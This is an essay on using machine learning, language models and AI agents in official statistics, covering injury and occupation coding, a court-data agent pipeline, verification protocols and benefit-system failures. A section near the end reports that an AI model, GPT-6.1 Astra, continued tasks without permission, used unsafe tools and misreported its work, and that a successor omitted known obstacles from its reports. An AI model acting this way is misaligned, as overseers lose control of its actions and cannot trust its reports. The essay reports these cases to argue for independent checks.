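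That estimate holds only as long as the new cases resemble the old ones. In the invented example, suppose the accidents change and the machine now codes only 60 percent of the 700 high-scoring cases correctly, while its scores stay the same and people are as accurate as before. The divided system then gets 420 + 165 = 585 codes right, fewer than the 690 that people would get right alone. Neither the scores nor the threshold would show that the machine had become less accurate.

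A model can also be well calibrated on average and badly wrong about one group. Suppose 70 of the 700 high-scoring cases involve a new disease, and the machine codes 14 of them correctly, along with 581 of the other 630. The total is still 595, or 85 percent, as expected. But 56 of the 70 new-disease cases have the wrong code, so any table about that disease would be almost worthless.

Measure's answer to unexpected changes is to move slowly, keep people involved, and hold back a sample of cases for continual reassessment. The sample also provides new human codes for training the next version of the model, in addition to the current model's output and the cases that were hardest for it. Measure's slides don't give the sample's size or any results from it.

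A proper reassessment needs an expert panel like the one that produced the gold standard, because ordinary clerks are wrong more often than the machine. At the old pace of five minutes per case, three people could each code 1,000 cases in a combined 250 hours, or 1 percent of the hours BLS used to devote to first-round coding each year. Experts who take more care would need longer, and the national office would still have to settle the disagreements, but even several times that amount would be a small fraction of the time needed to code every case by hand.

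### Taking authority back

A threshold can miss a change like the pandemic. A model trained on earlier injuries had no examples of covid-19 and might have coded an infected nurse's case as some other illness with a high score. For the 2020 survey, BLS sent every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona" to people, because such cases were new and common. The machine's share across the six codes fell from 85 percent to about 66 percent.

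The rule was a good safeguard because it did not depend on the model's own scores, but it was crude. It would have flagged a report of a worker who strained his back lifting a crate of Corona beer and missed one that said only "caught the virus from a patient". The first mistake takes up only a few minutes of a clerk's time, so a broad rule was sensible in a year when nobody could know how the model would behave. BLS applied the rule to whole cases, which probably explains why the machine's share of occupation codes fell by 25 percentage points even though a nurse's job title was no harder to code than before. Once people had coded enough covid-19 cases, BLS added them to the training data, and the machine's share recovered to about 92 percent in 2021.

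The second withdrawal followed BLS's adoption of a new version of its injury classification for 2023. Oh's slides from 2024 show the accident in the gym with what appear to be the new codes. The fracture has changed from 111 to 124, the fall from 422 to 4312 and the source from 6620 to 6624, but the occupation code is unchanged. The model had trained on cases with the old codes, which BLS had to convert. Measure had warned in 2017 that a new classification might require a return to manual coding until enough new examples existed.

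The machine still assigned most of the codes, about 81 percent across all six. Its share fell from 95 to 72 percent for nature of injury and from 93 to 81 percent for event, but rose from 83 to 89 percent for occupation, which has a separate classification. That contrast makes the new injury codes the obvious cause of the declines. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the drop to smaller and noisier training data. It does not mention any change to the thresholds, so most likely fewer codes scored high enough to pass them. By 2025, with a year of newly coded cases added, the machine was assigning 84 percent of the codes for the 2024 survey.

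In 2020, people had to recognise the problem and write a rule, while in 2023 the existing threshold seems to have automatically shifted much of the work to people. An office needs both safeguards because the scores may not fall when the model becomes less reliable. The new classification also made errors harder to notice in the results. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) warns of a break in the series for the 2023–2024 case data, so users cannot compare them directly with earlier figures. An unusual jump in one category might come from the new definitions or from the machine, and users cannot tell which from the published series alone.

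Taking authority back also requires people who can do the work. With about 281,000 cases a year and six codes for each, a drop in the machine's share from 92 to 81 percent gives clerks roughly 185,000 more codes to assign. At the old pace of about a minute per code, that would take some 3,000 hours, and the codes the machine leaves probably take longer than average. In its 2025 statement, BLS argued against running the survey less often partly because the states, which do much of the coding, could not keep skilled staff if their workload were uneven. A successful autocoder creates a similar problem, because the less work clerks have in most years, the harder it is to keep enough of them for a year when the machine assigns fewer codes.

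### Wider use in 2026

The Department of Labor's *AI Use Case Inventory* lists the autocoder as deployed, does not class it as high-impact, and describes staff as handling "complex or uncertain cases".

BLS now also runs the autocoder on records that employers send directly to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety. According to OSHA's *Injury Tracking Application (ITA) Case Detail Data Dictionary* (2026), the autocoder gives these records injury codes of only two digits and still uses the old classification. OSHA does not say that it chose two digits for accuracy, but Measure's test suggests that the choice helps. The neural network got 69.8 percent of event codes right in full detail and 86.7 percent at two digits. An office that does not trust a machine to assign the detailed code can still let it assign the broad group.

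OSHA assigns occupation codes to the same records with a different program, which comes from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a federal research body. OSHA does not validate the output, but it publishes a score between 0 and 1 beside each code and a flag when the occupation is unlikely for the industry. Users who want only the more reliable codes have to choose their own cutoff score, and they have no gold standard for estimating how many of the remaining codes are wrong.

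## Language models that code survey answers in Britain and the United States

The Bureau of Labor Statistics trained its injury coder on cases that clerks had already coded. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) instead has a general-purpose language model choose codes from the official list. ONS reported in December 2025 that it had started using this tool, ClassifAI, in April to code occupations in the Annual Survey of Hours and Earnings. This was the first time ONS had put generative AI directly into a statistical process. ClassifAI now also codes industries in the Business Register and Employment Survey, so its choices affect British figures on both pay and jobs.

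### How ClassifAI chooses a code

ONS had automated some coding long before this. The ONS Data Science Campus's *Automated coding of Standard Industrial and Occupational Classifications (SIC/SOC)* describes a program that matched answers against a set of rules and sent any it did not recognise to expert coders. Staff had to keep adding rules by hand.

ONS Data Science Campus' *ClassifAI* explains the newer method, retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant reference material and gives it to a language model with the question. The account covers a test version for industry codes, and the live version may differ in detail.

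Before any coding starts, a small language model turns every entry in the industry index into a list of numbers called an embedding. The entries are the official descriptions of the codes and the activities that belong under each one. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a survey answer arrives, the same model converts it too, and the program measures how close it is to each entry:

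similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Here a and b are the two lists, and a · b is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means the texts have little in common. The codes with the closest entries go on a shortlist.

A larger model, Google's Gemini Pro in the test, then reads the answer and the shortlisted descriptions and picks the best code. If it cannot choose one, it returns "uncodable" and suggests a question that would resolve the doubt. The program also saves the shortlist and a written reason for the choice.

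For "I do IT for a bank", the shortlist might include both banking and IT consultancy, and the larger model would have to apply the rule that the employer's business determines the industry. If the search leaves banking off the shortlist, the larger model cannot choose it. If the right code is on the shortlist in 95 percent of cases and the larger model picks it in 85 percent of those, about 81 percent of all codes are right. Staff can tell from the saved shortlist which step failed. The model's written reason is weaker evidence, because a model can write a convincing reason for a wrong code.

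The method's main advantage is that it needs no training data. When the injury classification changed, BLS had to retrain its model on newly coded cases. ONS is preparing to move to a new industry classification, and with ClassifAI it could replace the reference list without retraining a model. ONS would still need expert-coded examples to test how well the tool handled the new codes.

### What the 2026 figures measure

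The most detailed figures on results come from *AI zamiast ręcznej pracy. Brytyjski urząd liczy oszczędności w tysiącach godzin*, an article in the Polish newspaper *Rzeczpospolita* that relays a *Financial Times* report. It cites Andrew Banks, a senior data specialist at ONS, as saying that the tool raised the accuracy of industry coding from 71 to 80 percent and saved 350 hours of work a year on two surveys. These are presumably the two that ONS named in December.

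An increase from 71 to 80 percent means errors fell by almost a third, from 29 to 20 in every 100 codes. However, Rzeczpospolita does not say what ONS compared the codes with. In the earlier test, the ONS Data Science Campus measured how often the tool agreed with clerical coders on thousands of answers from October 2023 to March 2024. It counted only answers the clerks had been able to code, and found a marginal improvement over existing approaches. The 80 percent is probably also a rate of agreement with clerks, which is a serious limitation given how often the injury survey's clerks disagreed with the expert panel.

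The newspaper also does not report how detailed the codes were. UK industry codes have up to five digits, and a tool that picks the right broad sector can still get the last digits wrong.

The saving of 350 hours is modest, equal to ten weeks' work for one person at 35 hours a week. *Firmer footing* (Benford, 2026) reports that ClassifAI halved the processing time for occupation coding, but the task is small, so the saving is too. Better codes are the stronger reason to use the tool, if the accuracy figure holds up against a gold standard.

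A planned receipt scanner would save far more staff time. Households in the Living Costs and Food Survey hand over their shopping receipts, and staff need about three hours to process each household's. ONS says an image-reading model can extract and classify the items in a few minutes. Rzeczpospolita puts the expected saving at up to 7,500 hours a year, which is how long staff now take to process receipts from about 2,500 households. ONS first planned to start in April 2026, but ONS (2026) now gives a date of March 2027, the end of the financial year.

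The scanner will need the same checks for repeated errors as a coding tool. If the model misreads a supermarket's abbreviation for cooking oil as a cosmetic, it may do so on every receipt from that chain.

### A question before the code

Some answers have too little detail for any coder to code correctly. If a respondent writes only "school", ONS cannot tell whether they work in a primary or a secondary school, which have different codes. According to ONS, more than half of respondents to the Transformed Labour Force Survey give too little detail about their work. The survey runs mostly online, so there is usually no interviewer to ask for more.

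ONS's *Survey Assist*, a transparency record published in October 2025, describes a tool that asks people for missing detail while they fill in the form. If an answer matches a known entry, as "primary school" does, the tool assigns its code directly. Otherwise, ClassifAI produces candidate codes, and a language model judges whether another question would help choose between them. The prototype asks one open and one closed question, then uses all the answers to pick a code. Respondents never see or confirm the code. ONS plans to tell them that AI wrote the questions and to let them skip any that are unsuitable.

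ONS had not deployed the tool at the time of the record. It was developing the industry codes first and had not yet built the part for occupations. Rzeczpospolita has since reported on a test with 1,000 people, in which an extra question let ONS classify 43 percent of them more precisely, with no drop in the share who finished the survey.

This result is promising because it adds information that later checking could not recover. But a more precise code may still be wrong. Someone who works in a nursery attached to a primary school might pick "primary" because the closed question offers nothing better, which would produce a detailed code for the wrong kind of school. To find out how often this happens, ONS would have to give the full set of answers to experts, or compare the codes with what employers report.

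ONS says clerks will check the tool's individual codes during testing, but once it is live there will be too many to review and its decisions "will stand". The survey already codes its answers automatically, so the tool would not remove a human check. The older Labour Force Survey, which the newer survey may replace as the headline source in 2027, still uses some clerical coding.

The record names senior ONS officials in the surveys and digital services directorates as the tool's owners. The analysts who produce the statistics are responsible for making sure the totals are plausible and for explaining their limitations. ONS plans to run the tool regularly on a fixed set of coded answers, and to use the same set to measure the effect of the outside supplier's updates to the language model.

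In the terms of Webb's proposal, people approve the rules and the totals but not the codes. Even in a large survey, however, experts can audit the codes by rechecking a random sample. With 2,000 cases, they can estimate an accuracy of 80 percent to within about two percentage points, whether the survey collects 100,000 answers or a million.

The fixed set is not enough on its own because it can show changes in the tool but not in people's answers. A set from 2024, for example, contains no job titles that first appeared in 2026. ONS also calls the set "gold-standard" in one place and "clerically coded" in another, and ordinary clerks' codes would be enough only to test consistency.

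Follow-up questions also make new model versions harder to test. If a new version replaces "What type of school is it?" with "What do you teach?", the old test set has no answer to the new question. During development, ONS fills these gaps with replies from invented respondents, or personas. Personas are useful for catching a bad question early, but only a test with real people can show how they understand it. A bad question does more damage than a wrong code, because an office cannot go back to thousands of people and ask them a better one.

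### The Census Bureau's different choice

The US Census Bureau considered a method much like ClassifAI's for the American Community Survey but decided against it. Beckhusen and colleagues say its advantages include handling spelling mistakes and accommodating new job titles without retraining. They also warn that it can handle fine distinctions poorly and return plausible but wrong matches.

The bureau's contractors instead adapted Llama, an open model from Meta, by training a small set of additional weights on answers that clerks had coded in 2024. The model has two outputs, one for industry and one for occupation. Each is limited to codes on the official list, so the model cannot produce a code that does not exist. The model also uses each part of the form to interpret the others. For example, a healthcare occupation becomes more likely if the employer is a hospital.

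A model trained on past codes can repeat past mistakes, and the Census Bureau says a coding change in 2024 enlarged the residual category for office workers. Beckhusen and colleagues mention extra training on cases from 2023 and on "problematic" cases, which may have corrected the problem, but they do not say whether they removed or recoded the affected answers. ClassifAI is less prone to repeating past mistakes because it works from the official descriptions.

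The bureau's headline result is that clerks handle about 500,000 fewer cases a year than under the older program, which is a measure of workload, not accuracy. At the daily pace that Webb estimates for a clerk, those cases would take roughly 600 to 1,250 days of work, or 5,000 to 10,000 hours. That is at least 14 times as much time as ONS says it saves on its two surveys.

The error rates are harder to compare. The Census Bureau's rate is 6 percent, against the 20 percent implied by ONS's accuracy figure, but it covers only codes above the confidence threshold. Nearly half of the cases still go to a clerk. An equally good tool that had to code every answer would have a higher error rate.

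Lynda Laughlin, who heads the bureau's industry and occupation statistics branch, says in *Federal Statistics Enters the Age of AI — Carefully* (Gerard, 2026) that it is important to know where errors concentrate and how they affect the published figures. Both offices need this information, and they can't get it from a single accuracy rate.

### Why accurate codes can produce a wrong total

Suppose an industry really has 5 percent of all jobs. The model finds 80 percent of them and wrongly adds 1 percent of all the other jobs. The published share is then:

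published share = (true share × proportion found) + (share of other jobs × proportion wrongly added)

= (5% × 0.80) + (95% × 0.01) = 4% + 0.95% = 4.95%

This is almost exactly right, but only because the missed jobs (1 percent of the total) and the wrong additions (0.95 percent) nearly cancel out, as in the example of falls from ladders. The difference between them is called the net error.

Suppose the supplier updates the model, and the new version still finds 80 percent of the jobs that belong in a category but wrongly adds 2 percent of all other jobs.

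| Percentage of all jobs | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Truly in the industry | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Correctly placed there | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Wrongly placed there | 0.95 | 1.90 |
| Published share | 4.95 | 5.90 |
| Correctly sorted as in or out of the industry | 98.05 | 97.10 |

The industry appears to have grown by 19 percent, although the economy has not changed. In a workforce of 30 million, that would be 285,000 jobs that do not exist. The share of records the model codes correctly has fallen by less than one percentage point, so a manager who watched only that rate might well approve the update.

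The same update would also distort the industry's average pay. If workers who belong in the industry earn £20 an hour and those wrongly added earn £15, the average falls from £19.04 to £18.39. An analyst would see rapid growth and a 3 percent fall in average pay, and could easily attribute both to a wave of hiring in junior jobs. Both errors come from the same wrong additions, so the figures would be consistent with each other and pass a plausibility check, which makes it risky to rely on analysts to catch mistakes in the totals.

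Errors that stay the same do less damage to a time series. If the true share rises from 5 to 6 percent and the office keeps using the old version of the model, the published share rises from 4.95 to 5.74 percent. The published figures show growth of 16 percent instead of 20, which understates the change but gets its direction right. A slightly less accurate model that an office leaves alone can therefore be more useful for measuring trends than a more accurate one that keeps changing.

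### When the model changes

ONS has less control over changes to its model than the Census Bureau does. In 2025 it was using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash for Survey Assist and considering a move to the next version. It can use each version only as long as Google keeps it available. The Census Bureau has its own copy of an open model, so it can keep the model unchanged for as long as it likes and decide when to retrain it. But it has to maintain the system itself, and the program takes about six hours to run, compared with 20 minutes for the old one.

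Either office can measure the effect of an update, without any coding by experts, by having both versions of the model code the same survey answers. In the example above, the old version would put 4,950 of 100,000 jobs in the industry and the new one 5,900. Since the answers are identical, the whole difference comes from the model.

The comparison does not show which version is more accurate. To find out, experts can review a sample of the 950 jobs whose codes changed. This is a much better use of their time than reviewing a random sample of all jobs, most of which have the same code in both versions. If the experts find that nearly all the new codes are wrong, the office should reject the update. If the new codes are better, it can adopt the update and recode past years to keep the series consistent. Recoding past years was too expensive when clerks had to do it, but software makes it affordable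 if the office has kept the written answers.

Survey Assist would cause a break that recoding cannot repair, because people surveyed in earlier years were never asked the follow-up questions. The test version of the tool shows two codes for each person, one based on the original answers and one based on the answers after the follow-up. The difference between the two sets of totals is the effect of the follow-up questions. For live use, ONS has so far said only that it would probably flag codes that came from a follow-up. Saving both codes would cost very little and would let users separate the change in method from changes in the labour market.

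In late 2025, ONS replaced an older coding program, Gcode, with ClassifAI on the Inter-Departmental Business Register, its list of UK businesses. In its description of the 2026 business counts, carried in the catalogue of Dandy Booksellers (2026), ONS warns of some changes at detailed industry level and reports 93 percent agreement between the two programs on five-digit industry codes.

ONS is right to warn users, but the 93 percent agreement rate doesn't show how much each industry's total changed. The other 7 percent of businesses might have moved between industries evenly enough to leave every total the same, or they might all have moved into a few industries. Users need the old and new totals for each industry to know which happened.

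### What people should check

The case for human sign-off is strongest when an office changes models, because such changes are rare enough for someone to examine properly and can affect every table at once. Webb would have a person approve each upgrade after a fresh evaluation. That person should also see how the new version changes the totals, and the office should be able to return to the previous version.

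People also need to check error rates for particular groups. Suppose an industry employs 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the model finds 900 of the men but only 700 of the women. It has found 80 percent of the workers overall, as in the earlier example, but women seem to make up 44 percent of the industry instead of half. ONS plans to look for such problems in Survey Assist, both in parts of the classification and in jobs that people with protected characteristics are especially likely to hold.

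If experts recheck only the jobs that the model placed in an industry, they will find the wrong additions but none of the jobs it missed, because those are filed under other codes. They also have to check jobs under other codes, especially those for the industries most easily confused with that one. A random sample of 2,000 jobs would include only about 100 from even an industry with 5 percent of all jobs, so the estimated share of that industry's jobs that the model found would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

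Having staff routinely approve individual codes is hard to justify in a household survey, but there is a stronger case for it in business data, where some businesses are much larger than others. If an industry has 100,000 jobs and the model moves one company with 10,000 employees out of it, the industry's recorded employment falls by a tenth. A 93 percent agreement rate that counts businesses equally gives that company the same weight as a corner shop. ONS already has staff who deal directly with around 600 key businesses, and approving any change to those businesses' codes would take them little time.

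## AI agents that run several production steps in a row

ClassifAI and the Census Bureau's model each make one kind of decision about a record, and other programs or staff do the rest. An AI agent can take a file from arrival to a published estimate, using each step's output as the next step's input. An early mistake can then affect every later step before anyone looks at a result.

### Court figures that update themselves

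The Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, has a prototype that runs several production steps in a row for court data. Kim (2026) presented it in *Breaking the Bottleneck* at a National Academies workshop on 30 April 2026. Courts record their cases in different ways, and some report months later than others, so an office that waits for all of them publishes late.

Kim built the prototype with language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, Python code, and n8n, a tool that connects programs into an automatic workflow. The prototype standardises, checks, links and weights the data as each file arrives. The table shows the six steps he describes and where people are involved.

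| Step | What the system does | Where a person comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | Accepts a file whenever a court is ready | Court staff send the file |
| Standardisation | Converts the file to a common structure | Nowhere |
| Quality check | Looks for missing fields, unusual values and incomplete records, and corrects some problems itself | Staff review the records it flags |
| Storage | Adds valid records to the main database and puts unresolved ones in a log | Staff follow up the log if necessary |
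| Estimation | Produces provisional figures once coverage passes a set level | Nowhere, once someone has set the level |
| Sharing | Saves the new figures and can send them to dashboards and reports | Nowhere |

Kim says the design keeps human oversight, but once a court has sent its file, people handle only the problem records. If automatic sending is on, a figure can reach its users without anyone approving it. An office could easily add that approval by having the system hold each new estimate until a named person releases it.

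Kim's argument for the prototype is that final figures may arrive after the period when they would have been most useful. A court administrator planning staffing in July may find a figure that is 3 percent off more useful than an exact one the following year. Offices used to wait because cleaning and reweighting the data after every submission took too much staff time, but automation removes much of that work. Many countries already publish a first estimate of economic output and revise it later.

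Kim reports no error rates for the early figures, so it is unclear whether this is a good trade. The system is also still a prototype, and Engdahl writes in *Generative AI and Large Language Models in Official Statistics* that only 10 to 20 percent of models in statistical organisations reach robust production systems.

### How the weights work

The provisional estimate is a weighted sum over the courts that have reported:

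Ŷ = Σ wᵢyᵢ, for every court i in R

Here R is the set of courts that have reported, yᵢ is the figure from court i, and wᵢ is the weight given to court i so that it also represents some of the courts that have not reported. The system recalculates the weights as more courts report.

Suppose a state has 20 large courts with 5,000 cases each and 80 small courts with 500 each, for a total of 140,000 cases. Ten large courts and 60 small ones have reported. If the office gives every reporting court the same weight (100 ÷ 70, or about 1.43), the estimate is about 114,000, which is 18 percent too low because a smaller share of the large courts has reported. If the office weights the two groups separately, each reporting large court gets a weight of 2 and each small one about 1.33, and the estimate is exactly 140,000.

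But weights cannot correct for a difference nobody knows about. If the ten missing large courts are late because their caseloads have jumped to 6,000, the true total is 150,000 but the estimate is still 140,000. The published figure will rise by 7 percent as these courts report, and users may think cases are increasing week by week.

The coverage level also needs a careful definition. In this example, 70 percent of the courts have reported, but they handle only 57 percent of the cases, so a 60 percent threshold would allow publication if coverage is measured by courts and prevent it if coverage is measured by cases. A statistician has to choose the measure before the system runs. Gerard reports that David Matteson, director of the National Institute of Statistical Sciences, made a similar point at the April event, saying that statisticians should be partners from the beginning, not "downstream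 reviewers" who approve a finished system.

The weights also multiply mistakes. Suppose the agent reads the wrong column in one large court's file and counts charges instead of cases, which doubles the court's figure from 5,000 to 10,000. Because the court has a weight of 2, the extra 5,000 adds 10,000, or 7 percent, to the state total, even though the arithmetic is correct at every later step.

One remedy, proposed by Zhu (2026) in *When Statisticians Can Also Be AI Engineers, What Could We Build?*, is for agents to recognise when missing information could change an analysis and ask someone who knows the answer. In this case, the agent would ask the court whether each row is a case, a defendant or a charge. Zhu has built a tool that works this way for questions about cause and effect, but has not evaluated its scientific effectiveness.

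### How errors build up

Suppose a pipeline has eight steps and each one is right in 98 percent of runs. If the steps fail independently, the chance that a whole run is right is:

0.98 × 0.98 × … (eight times) = 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85

If a pipeline has eight steps, each with an independent 2 percent chance of error, about 15 percent of runs contain at least one error. A pipeline that runs weekly would have about eight faulty runs a year. Checks that halve each step's error rate would raise the chance of a fully correct run to 0.99⁸, or about 92 percent, and cut faulty runs to about four a year.

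Independence means that a failure at one step doesn't change the chance of a failure at another. This is rarely true when the same model carries out several steps. If all eight steps always failed together, 98 percent of runs would be fully correct instead of 85 percent, but in the other 2 percent every step would be wrong, including any step meant to catch the others' mistakes.

Shared faults also weaken the added checks. Suppose the checking model shares the fault behind half of each step's errors, so it misses all of those and catches half of the rest. The error rate per step then falls from 2 percent to 1.5 percent instead of 1 percent, and only 89 percent of runs are fully correct. A model that treated charges as cases when it standardised the file may well make the same mistake when checking it. An ordinary program that compares each court's total with last year's would flag the doubling,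 because it does not depend on the model's reading of the column.

The estimate of eight faulty runs a year also assumes that errors are independent from week to week. If the agent misreads a column heading in one brand of court software, it may repeat the mistake for every court that uses the software, in every run, until somebody notices. If nobody noticed for a year, all 52 runs would be wrong in the same direction.

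### Decisions lost between sessions

A language model works from the text it is given, which includes its instructions and the conversation so far. A new session starts without that text unless the software running the model supplies it. In a long session, the software may replace earlier text with a summary. Either way, the agent can lose an earlier decision or keep an outdated version of it.

Suppose that in March a statistician tells the agent to leave out the court in the state's largest city, because a software change duplicated its records, and to restore it when a corrected file arrives. She also raises the minimum coverage for publication from 60 to 75 percent of courts. The summary passed to the next session contains only "exclude the city court; publish at 60 percent".

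The agent then publishes when 60 percent of courts have reported, although the statistician thinks it is waiting for 75 percent. When the corrected file arrives in June, the agent still leaves the city court out, because the summary doesn't include the reason for the exclusion or when it should end. If the city court has 12,000 cases and the other 19 large courts have 5,000 each, the weights count the missing court as 5,000 cases. The state total is then 140,000 instead of 147,000, about 5 percent too low even after every court has reported.

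This kind of error is hard to notice because the program runs normally and the agent can describe its method fluently.

Human teams also lose track of decisions, especially when staff leave, and the remedy is much the same. The office should keep the current settings in a file outside the conversation, with a date, a reason and an end condition for each one. An ordinary program can read the required coverage level from that file and block publication if coverage is below it, so the check doesn't depend on the agent's memory. The office can also ask the agent to list its settings at the start of each session and use a program to compare them with the file. A written scope like the one in Webb's template prevents this kind of error only if the software enforces the current version at every run.

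### Evidence the assistant did not produce

Statisticians also use AI to write the programs that implement a method, and here too a check may have the same fault it is supposed to find. *Verify and Protect Before You Trust* (Tam, 2026) sets out a protocol for this work. Siu-Ming Tam is a statistical consultant who in 2014 drew up a plan for modernising the Australian Bureau of Statistics' methods.

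Tam's protocol has three roles. Before any testing begins, the methodologist chooses the method and sets the targets it must meet. The AI assistant writes the code, creates artificial populations whose true values are known, and runs the simulations. The auditor checks the results against something the assistant did not produce, and the office adopts the method only after this check. Tam says the auditor is the role people most often skip.

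He grades the auditor's independence at three levels:

- **Weak:** a new session of the same AI system, which has not seen the earlier reasoning. It can catch careless slips but not mistakes that the model makes consistently.
- **Stronger:** an AI system from a different provider. Tam requires at least this level.
- **Strongest:** a check from outside AI, such as a person who had no part in the work, a benchmark implemented in a different way, or real data with a known answer.

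Tam's minimum may be too low. He says that changing providers removes the blind spots of using a single model, but Webb notes that models from different companies still share many errors on hard cases.

Tam argues more broadly that responsible use of AI depends more on independent evidence that the method works and on protecting respondents' data than on how much of the work a person did or how much oversight there was at each step, though he thinks these matter too. This is persuasive for statistical programs, because someone who reads every line of code can still miss a wrong formula, while a test on data with a known total may expose it at once. People are still needed to choose the test and decide whether the result is good enough.

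An office that kept the original files from a past year could test the court pipeline at the strongest level. It would feed the files to the system in the order they arrived and compare each provisional estimate with the final figure. The office would then know the typical error at 60, 70 or 80 percent coverage, which a manager needs to set the publication level.

The protocol's confidentiality rules also apply to such a pipeline. Tam warns that an assistant that sends individual records to an externally hosted service can breach the conditions under which an office released the data. An office that wanted to use ChatGPT or Claude on court records would have to decide where the models run before giving them any defendant's file.

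### Tam's sampling test

Tam tried the protocol on a method for finding the smallest survey sample that meets precision targets both nationally and in each region. The method relies on a model that uses data from other regions to help produce estimates for regions with little data.

He set the targets in advance as a coefficient of variation (the standard error divided by the estimate) of 3 percent nationally and 8 percent for each region. On an artificial population, after some calibration, the method met every target with a sample 80 percent smaller, and a simulation with 1,000 repetitions confirmed the result.

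Tam then turned to an extract from the 2021 Australian census, and the first attempt found no possible reduction. He replaced the 8 percent target, which he had never checked against an outside standard, with the 25 percent cut-off that the Australian Bureau of Statistics publishes for state labour force estimates. This cut the number of people the method needed by 90 percent, from 42,018 to 4,203.

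Tam reports the change openly, and a published standard is better than a number nobody had checked. But his own checklist begins with stating the threshold before testing, and he looked for this standard only after the method had failed. The new target is also much looser. For a state with 10,000 unemployed people, a coefficient of variation of 8 percent gives a 95 percent range of roughly 8,400 to 11,600, while 25 percent gives roughly 5,000 to 15,000. The 90 percent saving therefore depends on accepting far less precise state figures.

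The checking program also had faults. An early version used a made-up design effect (the factor by which a survey's design increases its sampling variance) and treated a partly artificial variable as real data. Tam caught both problems before drawing any conclusions about the method.

The method in the case study produces a range around each estimate that should contain the true value 95 percent of the time. Tam drew 50 samples from the census extract and found that the range for employment in New South Wales contained the true value in only 70 percent of them. He traced the problem to a regression that fitted one national pattern to every state and missed the New South Wales employment rate by nearly two percentage points. When he gave each state its own baseline in the regression, the range contained the true value in 98 percent of the same 50 samples.

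The first check gave 98 percent, but it used the same samples he had used to find the problem. He therefore drew 50 new samples and fitted the model with a second program, written in another language, and got 86 percent.

The margin of error for the 86 percent result runs from 73 to 94 percent, which excludes the 95 percent target. Tam mistakenly says it contains the target, and so considers the result consistent with it. If the ranges worked 95 percent of the time, a result this low would occur in only about 1 percent of such tests, and the Northern Territory had the same result. The correction clearly helped, but the ranges in some states probably still work less than 95 percent of the time.

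Tam notes that one methodologist tested one method on one population, and he does not claim that other AI-assisted methods would save as much. A second session of the same kind of assistant reviewed the code, which is the weak level of independence and below his own minimum. He presents the second program as a stronger check, but he says in his acknowledgements that Claude helped prepare both programs, so they may share a misunderstanding of the method. He also stresses that passing the checklist does not show how a method will perform in use.

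Still, Tam says that with AI each diagnostic test took minutes to write and run, and that the same sequence of checks would otherwise have taken days. An office could use some of the time saved for a human audit.

### How reliable agents are now

The 98 percent success rate in the eight-step example was an assumption, and agents often do much worse on long tasks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software task a model can complete at a given success rate, with length defined as the time the task takes a person. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's 2025 results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50 percent success rate but only 25 minutes at 80 percent. Even 80 percent is low for a production step, because four independent steps at that rate would all succeed only 41 percent of the time.

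Newer models can handle much longer tasks, but the estimates are less certain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a task length of about 12 hours at a 50 percent success rate for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. These figures also come from software problems, and converting court files may be easier. An office therefore has to measure the error rate of its own steps.

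Reliability also varies widely by type of work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article, reports OpenAI figures showing that the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded in 79 percent of cases when monitoring model training but in only 25 percent when writing code to run models. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents.

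AI agents are still weak at tasks that need judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update found continued rapid progress on some tasks but weaker results where success is hard to check automatically. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. In the court pipeline, a program can check that the weights add up, but deciding whether the late courts resemble the others takes judgement.

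An agent may also do things that nobody authorised. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. It was also less likely than its predecessor to give up on difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI finds it hard to make a model persistent while keeping it within its permitted scope.

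An agent's persistence can be harmful in a statistical office. If a court's file has no column for the type of offence, the agent should stop and report the gap, but a very persistent one might infer the offence from other fields and carry on. The resulting records would be complete and could pass the quality check.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. Its safety documentation, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model behaves as intended, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. An agent like this might report that it had processed the week's court files without mentioning that it could not open three of them. The office should therefore have separate software count the files that arrive and the files that reach the database, and keep both counts where the agent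 cannot change them.

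## Benefit systems in Michigan and Australia that removed staff review

Benefit offices provide the fullest record of what can go wrong when a government removes staff from a decision. From October 2013 to August 2015, a computer system in Michigan decided tens of thousands of unemployment fraud cases by itself. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme billed hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients for overpayments that the government could not prove.

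Both systems applied fixed rules that officials had chosen, not modern AI, so their failures do not show how accurate language models are. The two cases are useful because both governments removed staff checks from an existing process and later had to measure the harm.

### How a mismatch became a fraud finding

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, cost $47 million and handled claims for the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency. It looked for fraud by comparing claimants' reports with those of their employers.

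A mismatch can have an innocent cause. Northern Express, a Michigan newspaper, describes a claimant whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. She had to report her income weekly, so she split each payment evenly between the two weeks. If she earned $100 one week and $140 the next, for example, she would have reported $120 for each. Her employer gave the state the actual weekly amounts, the figures did not match, and MiDAS issued a fraud finding without human review. It took her a year and a half to get the finding overturned.

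According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (2020), MiDAS responded to a mismatch by sending the claimant a questionnaire, due within 10 days online or 14 days on paper. If no answer came in time, the program recorded that the claimant had intentionally misled the state. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same result, even when the claimant had indicated that any false information was unintentional. The program could not judge intent, which separates fraud from a mistake.

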